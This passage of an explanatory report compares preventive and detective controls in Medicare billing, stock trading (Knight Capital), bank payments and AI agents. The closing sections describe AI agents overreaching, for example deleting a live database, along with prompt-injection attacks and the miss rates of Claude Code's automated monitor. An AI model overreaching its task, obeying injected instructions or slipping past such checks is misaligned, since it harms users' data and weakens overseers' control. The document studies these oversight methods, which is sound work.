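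Hospitals had good reason to respond, because they make the same decision thousands of times and the auditors told them in writing what was wrong with each rejected bill. They took about two years to reduce unnecessary admissions, whereas other studies found that spending drops almost at once when the government pursues Medicare fraud, so many of the admissions were probably honest misjudgments. The employer of the clerk who invented Allied Office Services can gain less from changed behavior. After she fires him, his behavior no longer matters to her, so she gains only if his successor or colleagues hear what happened. A firm that keeps the matter quiet to avoid bad publicity may lose some of that benefit.

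An organization can also compare the gains from improving each part of its detection. If the owner finds the clerk's theft after a year and recovers 30%, the firm loses $32,760. Doubling the recovery share to 60% would reduce the loss to $18,720. Finding the theft in half the time would reduce it to $16,380, as would deterring half of such thefts, on average. Reading the statements more often to find theft sooner is likely to cost less than hiring a lawyer to recover more.

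Later detection works best with a regular supplier who sometimes bills twice. The company finds the mistake at its next monthly review, and the supplier can repay the money and has a reason to fix its billing. Detection works worst when a stranger sends one forged invoice, because the company may learn of it only when the real supplier complains about not being paid.

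## When do firms or regulators go back to blocking in advance?

Firms and regulators tend to go back to blocking when losses build up faster than people can notice them, or when the money is gone by the time they do. US stock markets had the first problem by 2010 because computers were sending orders within thousandths of a second. A reviewer who spotted an error after two minutes could be far too late.

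### Checks before each trade

Brokers can trade directly on an exchange, and many let hedge funds and other customers send orders under the broker's identifier. Some of these orders used to bypass the broker's systems and go straight to the exchange, which made trading faster. Some brokers applied no checks to these orders, a practice traders called "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for every trade but might not know about a trade until after it happened.

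The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended naked access with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) describes a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A company that pays 1,000 invoices a month would take ten years to pay 120,000.

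Under the rule, automated checks must reject an order before it reaches the market if it would put the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, or if it looks like a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself and can't rely on a customer's assurance that the customer has its own. The broker must review the checks at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The SEC kept detection as well, by requiring that surveillance staff receive reports of trades immediately.

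The SEC also worried about people who had nothing to do with the faulty program. On May 6, 2010, US markets fell more than 5% in minutes and soon recovered, and the SEC feared that one broker's error could spread just as quickly.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Most of the rule applied from July 14, 2011, and the rest from the end of that November. On August 1, 2012, the broker Knight Capital, which handled roughly 10% of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

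Knight's SMARS software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new program for small investors, so Knight began installing new code on the eight SMARS servers in stages on July 27. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

That server still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders for the new program would start the old function on the eighth server. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't test whether Power Peg still stopped correctly.

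Between about 8:01 a.m. on August 1 and the market open, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth sent orders nonstop. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades the system couldn't match to customers' orders. The account collected such trades from several sources, so the staff couldn't quickly tell where the position was coming from.

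Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the problem while SMARS kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

Knight stopped the orders at around 10:15. By then, it had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, accidentally buying about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and selling about $3.15 billion in the other 74. The loss on these positions averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. If staff had disconnected SMARS after five minutes, Knight might have lost about $50 million.

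Knight had both preventive and detective controls, but neither could stop this. It checked customers' orders before they reached SMARS but did too little to check the orders SMARS sent out. Its main risk monitor showed trades only after they had happened. The monitor didn't display the limits or send alerts, so somebody had to watch the screen and know the limits from memory. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

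Knight's account with the unexplained trades had a limit of $2 million, but going over it didn't stop the trading. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second, and an automatic stop at $100 million would have taken effect after about 41 seconds. Knight would then have lost about $7 million, if the loss was proportional to the size of the positions.

Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the new rule. The staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS failed. That October, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because another system used leftover test data in live trading. Knight fixed that system but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

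Knight probably lacked these checks because nobody there had thought of this kind of failure. Saving money is a less likely explanation. If a second technician had needed an hour, at $100, to check the installation, the check would have been worthwhile even with only a one in 4.6 million chance of preventing a $460 million loss. Knight also had to bear that loss itself, so it had good reason to be careful.

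A broker violates the Market Access Rule by lacking proper checks, whether or not it loses money. So the SEC could have penalized Knight before August 2012 if it had known about the gaps. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty more than a year after the loss, in its first enforcement action under the rule. The rule required preventive checks, but the SEC learned that Knight's were inadequate only when they failed.

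Brokers still make similar mistakes. In *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, lists common faults. Some firms set limits that make no sense for their business, or exempt certain types of order from the checks. Others raise a customer's limit for the day without making sure it goes back down.

FINRA also describes "soft" blocks, which staff can release after looking at an order. It recommends that staff record their reasons and that a supervisor review the releases separately. Hospital overrides work the same way, but a firm can combine soft blocks with "hard" blocks, which reject an order outright. For example, a trader might release a soft block on an unusually large order, while a hard block still stops the firm from exceeding its capital limit.

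### Instant payments

A bank transfer that takes seconds leaves less time to get the money back. A fraudster who sends a forged invoice may have moved the payment through several other accounts before the victim notices anything.

British banks introduced a payee-name check, Confirmation of Payee, in 2020. Before a customer pays someone new, the customer's bank asks the recipient's bank whether the name matches the account. The customer is told whether it is a match, a close match or no match, and can usually still make the payment. Paying despite a mismatch is a bit like an override, except that the customer doesn't have to give a reason and no one reviews the decision.

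A name check works well against a forged invoice that pairs a genuine supplier's name with a fraudster's account number. It works less well if the fraudster has persuaded the customer to expect a different name, or has opened an account under a name similar to the supplier's.

Since October 30, 2024, British banks have also been able to delay a suspicious payment. Normally the money has to arrive by the end of the next business day. If a bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the customer, and needs time to investigate, it has until the end of the fourth business day.

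The EU's 2024 Instant Payments Regulation requires instant euro transfers to arrive within ten seconds, which is too little time for an employee to phone the customer. Software can compare two names in that time, and since October 9, 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a free payee-name check for both instant and ordinary euro transfers.

Delays are worthwhile only if the bank is fairly good at choosing which payments to hold. Suppose a bank handles a million payments, including 100 frauds of £2,000 each. It holds 1,000 payments and stops 60 of the frauds, saving £120,000. It also delays 940 legitimate payments, so the holds are worthwhile only if each delay costs the people involved less than about £128 on average. That may be true of a payment for a sofa, but a late deposit on a house could cost much more.

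It is hard to measure how much fraud the British delays have prevented, because Britain also began requiring banks to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud in the same month, October 2024. That gave banks another reason to stop it, so a fall in fraud after that date could come from either change. The effect of the name checks is also hard to measure, because banks adopted them over several years while fraudsters were changing their methods.

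### Medicare's ambulance rides

Medicare had trouble both finding improper ambulance rides and recovering the money it had paid for them, even though rides are much slower than trades or transfers. Medicare pays for an ambulance only if a patient can't travel safely any other way. People with kidney failure usually need dialysis, a treatment that cleans the blood, three times a week. Some ambulance companies drove dialysis patients who could have gone by car, and some paid the patients to take part.

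Medicare spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million of these rides between 2003 and 2017, or about $205 per ride (Eliason, League and colleagues, *Ambulance Taxis*, 2025). Rides more than tripled between 2003 and 2014, while the number of patients with kidney failure rose by only 54%.

At first the government paid ambulance companies' bills and took fraudulent companies to court afterward. In December 2014, Medicare began requiring advance approval for regular ambulance rides in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina. The company had to submit documents showing that the patient needed an ambulance. Medicare extended the requirement to five more states and Washington, DC, in January 2016, and finished extending it nationwide in August 2022.

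Eliason and colleagues compared changes in Medicare's payments in places where approval had begun with changes elsewhere. They did the same for places where the government, or a private whistleblower suing on its behalf, had brought a first criminal or civil case. Approval reduced payments by 68% over the next two years. Criminal cases reduced them by 19%, and civil cases had no clear effect.

The estimate for approval is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 36% to 84%. But another study, *Evaluation of Prior Authorization in Medicare Nonemergent Ambulance Transport* (Contreary, Asher and Coopersmith, 2022), found a similarly large effect. Spending on regular nonemergency rides fell by 77%, with no clear evidence of a significant change in patients' health.

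The government could already sue anywhere in the country, so the study measures what approval added to the threat of lawsuits. It can't show how well approval would have worked without that threat.

### Did patients miss their treatment?

Missing dialysis can make patients seriously ill, but Eliason and colleagues found no sign that requiring approval kept patients from getting there. Patients attended almost exactly as many sessions as before, and the researchers could rule out a fall of even 0.6%. Hospital stays didn't rise either.

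Fewer than 5% of dialysis patients took such a ride in a typical month, so harm to these riders might not show up in an average across all patients. The researchers therefore looked separately at patients who had taken at least 100 rides before approval began. They found no harm in this group either, but deaths were so rare that the margin of error includes a rise of up to about a quarter. The attendance figures are more reassuring, because missing dialysis is the most obvious way losing a ride could hurt someone.

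The patients who still rode were also sicker, as you would expect if requiring approval mainly removed people who didn't need an ambulance. The typical rider used ambulances in six different months over two years before approval was required, and in three afterward.

### Why the lawsuits did less

Companies had little reason to fear being taken to court. Eliason and colleagues estimate that about 1,150 companies may have provided fraudulent rides between 2007 and 2014. Only 28 of them (2.4%) faced criminal cases, and 44 (3.8%) faced civil ones.

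Even when the government won, many companies didn't pay in full. In 27 cases where researchers could find out what happened, the government had recovered 51% of what it was owed. In 11 of them, it had received less than a fifth. An owner could spend the money and close the company before the case was over.

The companies that the government pursued had received an average of about $5.4 million each from Medicare. The researchers estimate that, given how unlikely a case was, a fraudulent company could expect legal action to cost it about $72,000. Leaving aside the risk of jail, fraud would make money for any company with a profit margin above about 1.4%.

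Soon after companies faced criminal charges, Medicare's payments to them fell nearly to zero, while companies facing civil cases carried on much as before. The risk of jail probably explains the difference. A company with no money can ignore a fine, but its owner can still go to prison.

Still, the first criminal case in a district reduced Medicare's spending there by an estimated $615,000 a month, while a case costs the government perhaps $300,000. About 85% of the reduction came from companies that hadn't been charged with a crime. But further cases in the same district didn't seem to deter many more companies, so the government couldn't have matched the effect of requiring approval in advance just by prosecuting more companies.

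Approval was also cheap. Medicare's chief actuary estimated it would cost $38.1 million nationwide in the first year and $28.6 million a year after that. Requiring approval saved more than $300 million in the pilot states in two years. One approval covers many rides, which helps keep the cost down. The researchers estimated that the paperwork cost no more than about $90 per successful request. If an approval lasted two months and the patient took 20 rides a month, that would be $2.25 per ride, compared with the $205 Medicare paid.

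The biggest difference from the invoice example is how common bad actions were. Only one invoice in 200 was bad, while Medicare rejected 65% of approval requests in 2015. Some rejected patients may have needed an ambulance, but doctors and companies told Medicare's evaluators that rejections usually happened because the patient didn't meet the existing criteria, not because of a mistake on a form.

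An ambulance company with a few vehicles can easily close, unlike the hospitals that Medicare audited after payment. About a quarter of the companies providing these rides stopped after approval began.

### When the cheapest choice for a firm is wrong for others

Knight lost its own money, but its trades also affected other investors. In 75 stocks, Knight made up more than 20% of trading and contributed to price changes of over 5%. Some investors got worse prices than they should have and others got better ones, and Knight's losses don't include these effects.

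In the invoice model, the company bears the whole loss. Now let s be the share that falls on outsiders, such as customers or taxpayers. The company counts only

(1 − s) × L

when it decides how to check its invoices. If recovered money is divided in the same proportion, the best approval limit for everyone together is still $2,640. But the company will choose a limit of $2,640 / (1 − s).

| Share of the loss on outsiders | Limit the company chooses |
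|---|---|
| 0% | $2,640 |
| 25% | $3,520 |
| 50% | $5,280 |
| 80% | $13,200 |
| 95% | $52,800 |

Suppose a bad invoice costs $5,000 and outsiders bear half of that. The company saves 38 cents per invoice by reviewing invoices only after payment, rather than also requiring approval beforehand. But this costs outsiders about $6.50 per invoice, for a net loss of more than $6.

Outsiders can also bear the cost of false blocks, which leads a company to block too much. In the invoice example, false blocks cost about $1 per invoice. If suppliers bore all of that, the company would start requiring approval at about $2,260 instead of $2,640. Government offices in Punjab had a similar problem, because the approvers didn't suffer from the delays they caused.

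Britain's reimbursement rule reduces s for bank fraud. Since October 7, 2024, banks have had to repay most individuals and very small businesses that fraudsters trick into sending money within Britain, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half. The recipient's bank now has more reason to look for fraudsters among its own customers than it did when the victim bore the loss.

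But a bank that has to reimburse customers for fraud and not for delays may hold too many payments. The British rules partly address this by requiring the bank to cover any interest and charges that a delay causes, but it doesn't have to compensate the customer for losing a house purchase or spending a day on the phone.

### Shavell on when the law should step in

A regulator can make firms pay for the harm they cause, or it can require them to prevent it. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, studied when each is better. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies enforcement methods by the kind of penalty, when they apply and who starts them. He returned to the subject in a 2003 book chapter, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*.

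The law can prevent an act, punish the act, or punish only the harm it causes. To protect a reservoir, a town could put a fence around it, fine anyone who dumps waste in it, or charge polluters for the damage. The fine falls between the other two, since the town can impose it even if the water stays clean.

For Shavell, whether the government should act before or after harm occurs depends partly on who knows more about the danger. If the government doesn't know how risky an act is, it does better to penalize harm after it occurs, because people who know the risk will take the expected penalty into account. If the government knows that an insecticide causes cancer and farmers don't, the threat of a later penalty won't make them careful. The government should then ban the insecticide, or warn farmers if it can do so cheaply.

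In stock trading, a broker understands its own software and customers better than the SEC does, while the SEC may see more clearly how an error could spread through the market. The Market Access Rule fits this split in knowledge fairly well, because the SEC requires the checks but lets brokers choose the limits. Knight, however, didn't know its own software as well as the theory assumes.

Waiting for harm before imposing a penalty also works only if the penalty can change people's behavior. Shavell gives the example of an act that gains a person 50 but has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the act does more harm than good on average.

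Suppose someone can gain 50 from an act that has a 10% chance of causing harm, and the law punishes him only if the harm occurs. He can't pay more than he owns, so if he has assets of 200, he faces a 10% chance of losing 200, an expected penalty of 20. That is less than his gain, so he goes ahead. He would need assets of at least 500 for the threat of punishment to deter him.

If the law instead fines him 100 for the act itself and he is certain to be caught, he will stop as long as he owns at least 50. A smaller penalty is enough because he always has to pay it. If the police noticed only half of such acts, he would need assets of at least 100 for the fine to deter him. Neither kind of fine will deter someone who owns almost nothing, so the law has to prevent the act or threaten jail.

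The ambulance companies were much like the person with assets of 200. They were unlikely to face a case, and they could spend the money before the case ended. Eliason and colleagues calculate that requiring approval in advance would have deterred more fraud even if every fraudulent company had been certain to face a civil case.

Shavell also considers what each method costs to run. To stop people from driving badly, the government could put a police officer in every car. At $50 an hour, the officer would add $25 to a half-hour trip and would nearly always be watching someone drive normally. Shavell calls this absurdly expensive, and fining bad drivers is much cheaper. But a fence around a reservoir may cost less than having police watch for polluters day and night.

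These costs change with technology. A device that keeps a car below the speed limit cheaply does part of the officer's job, although it can't detect whether the driver is taking someone to the hospital. Automated checks made it practical to examine every stock order, which no team of people could have done at 1,000 orders a second.

### Can breach reporting lead firms to prevent too little?

When criminals steal a company's data, its customers often suffer too. Many governments therefore require companies to report security breaches, so that the authorities can warn others. But a company that fears a fine for failing to report a breach may spend its money on finding breaches instead of preventing them.

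Laube and Böhme's *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* explores this with a mathematical model of two identical companies, each dividing a budget between ordinary business, prevention and detection. Each extra dollar spent on prevention or detection helps less than the one before. A company loses 0.9% of its budget if it detects a breach and 50% if it doesn't, because the attacker then has time to spread through its network.

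Without a reporting law, each company in the model spends 15.1% of its budget on detection and only 1.3% on prevention. According to the model's formulas, it then has a 93% chance of a breach and a 56% chance of detecting one. It accepts frequent breaches because those it detects cost little.

Under the reporting law, each breach costs a company another 1.1% of its budget in paperwork and lost business. The authorities pass on what they learn, so one company's spending also helps protect the other. Auditors find every unreported breach and fine the company responsible for reporting it. They can't tell whether the company hid the breach or never noticed it, so companies spend more on detection to avoid fines for breaches they missed.

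With a fine of 1% of the budget, each company spends about 15.5% on prevention and 0.9% on detection. A planner maximizing their combined profit would choose roughly 16.5% and 0.2%. The fine leads the companies to spend too much on detection, and they spend too little on prevention because neither counts how its own prevention benefits the other.

In the model, this holds whatever the size of the fine, which affects only which control gets more money. With a low fine, prevention gets more, as the planner would want. Laube and Böhme warn that with a high fine, detection may get more. With their figures, however, the fine would have to be about 68% of the company's budget, or about $680 million for the $1 billion budget they suggest is typical. A German law they mention has a maximum fine of €100,000.

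If the authorities can't make good use of the reports, Laube and Böhme advise against enforcing the law, because the companies' own choices already give the highest total profit. But the model includes only profits, not customers' losses from data theft. If those losses were included, spending 1.3% on prevention could be far too little even without a reporting law.

The exact percentages don't mean much for real companies. In the model, raising the cost of a detected breach from 0.9% to 2% of the budget moves almost all the security spending from detection to prevention, and a real security department is unlikely to change that abruptly. Laube and Böhme also assume that sharing information makes companies' controls more effective, which they acknowledge nobody has yet shown.

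The effect of the fine is easier to believe, because a company that is fined for every breach it fails to notice has an obvious reason to look harder. A regulator could avoid this effect by fining companies that lack basic preventive controls, much as the SEC can with brokers. Laube and Böhme's model doesn't include such fines.

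## How are the actions of AI agents checked today?

People who use AI agents can approve each action in advance, limit what the agent can reach, have software check its actions, or let it work and look at the result afterward. Many combine these methods. The most detailed figures are for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Its developer, Anthropic, has published how often users approve the agent's actions and how often its automated check is wrong. Anthropic sells Claude Code and ran or commissioned the tests behind those figures.

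### One command under four arrangements

Suppose a developer at the company that buys office chairs asks an agent to find out why the payment program rejects some valid invoices. The agent reads the code, edits two files and runs the tests. The tests fail because of old data, so it decides to delete the test database and build a new one. But it mistakenly starts to delete the live database, which holds the company's real invoices.

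If the company requires permission for each action, the agent's software shows the developer the delete command and waits for her to agree. This advance check saves the invoices if she notices which database the command names.

A restricted environment, or sandbox, lets the agent access only certain folders and network addresses. If the live database isn't one of them, the agent's commands to it fail even when no developer is watching.

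An automated check examines an AI agent's command before it runs and blocks it if it looks dangerous or goes beyond what the developer asked for. In Claude Code, a second AI model does this check.

If the agent acts freely and someone reviews its actions later, the command runs. The developer learns about it from the agent's log, or from a colleague who can't find an invoice, and then needs a backup to restore the data.

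Later review is the only detective control. The other three are preventive. A permission prompt depends on the developer's attention every time it appears, while a restricted environment requires attention mainly when somebody sets it up.

### Why people stop reading the prompts

Claude Code at first let the agent read files freely but prompted the user for approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic had reported 93% earlier that year.

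As with the change advisory boards, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic compares it with how users respond when the agent presents a plan for approval, which they reject 39% of the time. Users do reject some requests, then, but they may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently. That reason doesn't apply to a command that lists the files in a folder.

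Users' settings are better evidence than how quickly they approve actions, because changing a setting is a deliberate choice to stop the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have either bypassed the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

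An independent study, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), found much the same. It drew on interviews with 18 people who use agents in software work and a later survey of 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

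Salerno and colleagues recruited respondents through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views on the subject may be overrepresented. People also tend to overstate how careful they are. But the respondents' attention seems to vary with the risk, since 77% said they look more closely at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

### Would people notice a dangerous command?

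Anthropic had a research vendor test whether people would approve a dangerous command when using Claude Code. The 1,053 paid testers worked in a project set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

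The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of them (89%).

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both controls would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the automated check alone. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the automated check missed. Bodnar's objection to Cushing's model applies here too, because the two controls tend to miss the same commands.

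Testers blocked the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester faced only one such command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor placed the command at random. If testers who clicked quickly also got through more prompts, part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

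A tester had little to lose if somebody else's practice project broke, whereas the developer in the example could lose her company's invoices. That would make the study understate how careful people are at work. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

The larger gap is that Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the automated check in this study blocked safe commands. That figure matters because a control that refused every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. Someone also had to decide which commands counted as dangerous, and choosing commands similar to those the automated check was built to stop would favor that check.

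### An experiment where people did better

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

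People who had to approve every action blocked the seven unrequested ones 59.6% of the time, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study. This doesn't mean that people outside software are better reviewers, because they made only 18 decisions, the actions were described in plain language instead of computer commands, and they could reasonably refuse more than a third of them. Anthropic's testers saw one bad request in a stream of harmless ones. An employee supervising an agent all day is probably closer to the testers' position.

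The people in Yan's experiment also disagreed about which actions to block. Among those who had to approve each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to, and only 32% let it buy the lounge pass. Participants may have welcomed some of the "missed" actions.

In another group, an AI model reviewed each action first. It approved eight of the 11 necessary actions and passed the other three to the participant, along with all seven unrequested ones. The participants blocked only 53.9% of the unrequested actions. With fewer prompts, they spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with eight in the group that reviewed every action, but they didn't block a larger share of unrequested actions than that group did.

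A final group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Yan recruited part of this group later than the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

Both experiments used artificial tasks. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on how people oversee AI either measures artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual.

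### Restricted environments

An organization can avoid many of these decisions by limiting what the agent can reach. In Claude Code's restricted environment, the agent can read files and change those in its workspace, but it has no network access unless the user allows it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84%. With fewer prompts, developers may read each one more carefully.

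Anthropic goes further in Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work. Its users often can't read computer commands, so asking them to approve one would achieve little. The agent runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one, and that code can reach only the folders the user has shared and any services she has connected.

The agent can still damage anything inside the limits. If the developer's workspace includes the only copy of the invoices, the restriction doesn't protect them. The restriction also takes work to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new thing the agent needs, and many tasks need the network.

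Restricting an agent can make it harder to monitor. Companies asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't track what happened inside Cowork's virtual machine. It couldn't because the barrier around the agent also kept the software out. Administrators can retrieve logs afterward, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as watching live.

### What the automated check examines

Claude Code's automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, examines only some actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes three tiers.

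Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. Commands that the user has specifically allowed also run without a check, unless the rule allowing them would permit almost any command.

The agent can also edit files inside the project without a check. Programmers normally keep projects under version control, which records every change and can restore earlier versions, so the developer can review and undo the edits later. This is close to Povey's requirement that a system should allow a questionable action only if someone can reverse it. In the invoice model, the recovery share is nearly 100% if someone reviews the edits before the faulty code goes into use.

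An AI model judges the remaining actions before they run. These include shell commands, requests to websites, and changes to files outside the project. The delete command in the example would fall into this tier.

The model judges actions in two stages. It first applies a quick yes-or-no filter that leans toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model considers it again at greater length and makes the final decision. The model gets the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

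Most of what Anthropic hopes to stop is overreach, where an agent tries to help but does more than the user wanted. In one case, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the company's shared computers for a job with a similar name and tried to delete the closest match, which could have belonged to a colleague.

After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A false block therefore tends to mean only that the agent has to try again, whereas a false block in the invoice example costs $50.

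### How often the check is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real actions by agents its employees were using. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. The quick filter alone would have blocked 8.5%.

Anthropic also tested the check on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what an employee wanted. It missed 17% of these, or about nine. The quick filter alone would have missed 6.6%, so adding the second stage lets more bad actions through but causes far fewer interruptions. An agent would use up its 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions at the filter's 8.5% rate of false blocks, and after about 5,000 at the 0.4% rate with both stages.

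The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterward, so, as in the ACFE's fraud survey, it leaves out the cases nobody noticed. If the check tends to overlook the same actions as people do, as the study with 1,053 testers suggests, its true miss rate is higher than 17%.

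Other tests gave lower miss rates.

| Test of the automated check | Bad actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real overreach at Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data outside, March 2026 | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands in the tester study, published August 2026 | 1,053 | 11% |
| Invented attacks by Apollo Research, published August 2026 | not given | 7% |

Apollo Research, an AI safety company in Britain, worked with Anthropic on the last of these. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the check in response to Apollo's attacks. Anthropic had already seen some of the attacks used to measure the 7% rate, but the check also improved on a separate set of unseen attacks.

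The check had its highest miss rate, 17%, in the only test that used real bad actions. Anthropic has changed the check since March, so this figure may be out of date, but its August announcement doesn't include a new one for real bad actions.

Even if the check rarely blocks good actions, most of its blocks may be mistakes. Suppose one in 1,000 checked actions is overreach. Out of 10,000 actions, the check would stop about eight of the ten bad ones and about 40 good ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes.

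At Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check is "doing real work". But false blocks alone could produce that figure. With a false-block rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would include a block if each had 26 checked actions, all of them harmless.

### Did the check reduce harm in real use?

Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm each session had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that nobody had clearly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

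These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 automated ones. Then about six manual sessions and seven automated ones would have done serious harm, making auto mode slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't give the numbers needed to rule this out. Users also chose their own mode, and someone working on a live database may well have preferred to approve each command.

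The company Trajectory Labs tested resistance to prompt injection for Anthropic. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file to make the agent work for them instead of the user. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in OpenAI's coding agent Codex with a similar check.

The Claude result is little evidence of how well auto mode works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models with the check turned off, which left almost nothing for it to stop. The OpenAI result is more useful for judging automated checks in general, because 19.03% of attempts succeeded without Codex's check and the check apparently prevented about two-thirds of them. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published the results, so Codex may now perform differently.

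Anthropic concludes that auto mode is at least as safe as the way typical users handle prompts. But in March it wrote that someone who had been reading every prompt closely would arguably be worse off with auto mode, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Letting the agent finish first

Anthropic's documentation recommends bypassing all the checks only in isolated environments, where the agent can't do much damage. A developer who bypasses them on her own computer is relying on whatever review she does later.

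In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, where respondents could choose more than one answer, 52% said they check the result once the agent has finished, and 40% said they let it run with little monitoring. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver some software. He expected to read nothing, test whether it worked, and ship it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by looking only at what it produces, and that thorough testing beforehand costs too much for most deployers. In the example, the agent's two edited files might be exactly right, but a developer who reviewed only those files wouldn't know that the invoices were gone. She would need a record of every action, and 58% of Salerno's respondents wanted their tools to keep a lasting one.

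Reviewing code after an AI agent has written it can still prevent harm to customers. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning, according to *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories on Anthropic's website (Vorwerck, 2026). The engineers see the code after the agent writes it but before anyone uses it, so their review is a detective control on the agent's edits and a preventive control on the software's release.

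It also replaces hundreds of small approvals with three large ones. People may be better at judging the large ones, since they reject plans much more often than single commands. But a large change takes longer to read than a small one, and an agent running overnight can do things that don't appear in any of the three changes.

### Other agents and the new defaults

For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that the companies mostly offered either frequent permission prompts or automated decisions that users could barely see or control.

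OpenAI's products differed a lot. Codex usually asked the user, and its automated check was off unless they turned it on. ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked for approval of every action covered by its permission settings, and the researchers found no way to give approval in advance. But in agent mode, where ChatGPT operates a browser on a remote computer, they found no way to set permissions, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking.

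The name of a setting can also mislead. The researchers chose "Needs approval" in Anthropic's Claude chatbot, but Claude still created an email draft without asking them. A draft does little harm, but a company that assumes a person approved every action under this setting will be wrong about some of them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the check in March 2026 as a preview for customers on the Team plan and advised users to keep using isolated environments. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the individual and Team plans, which matters because many people never change the defaults. Larger businesses on the Enterprise plan, and companies that get Claude through a cloud provider, still had to turn it on.

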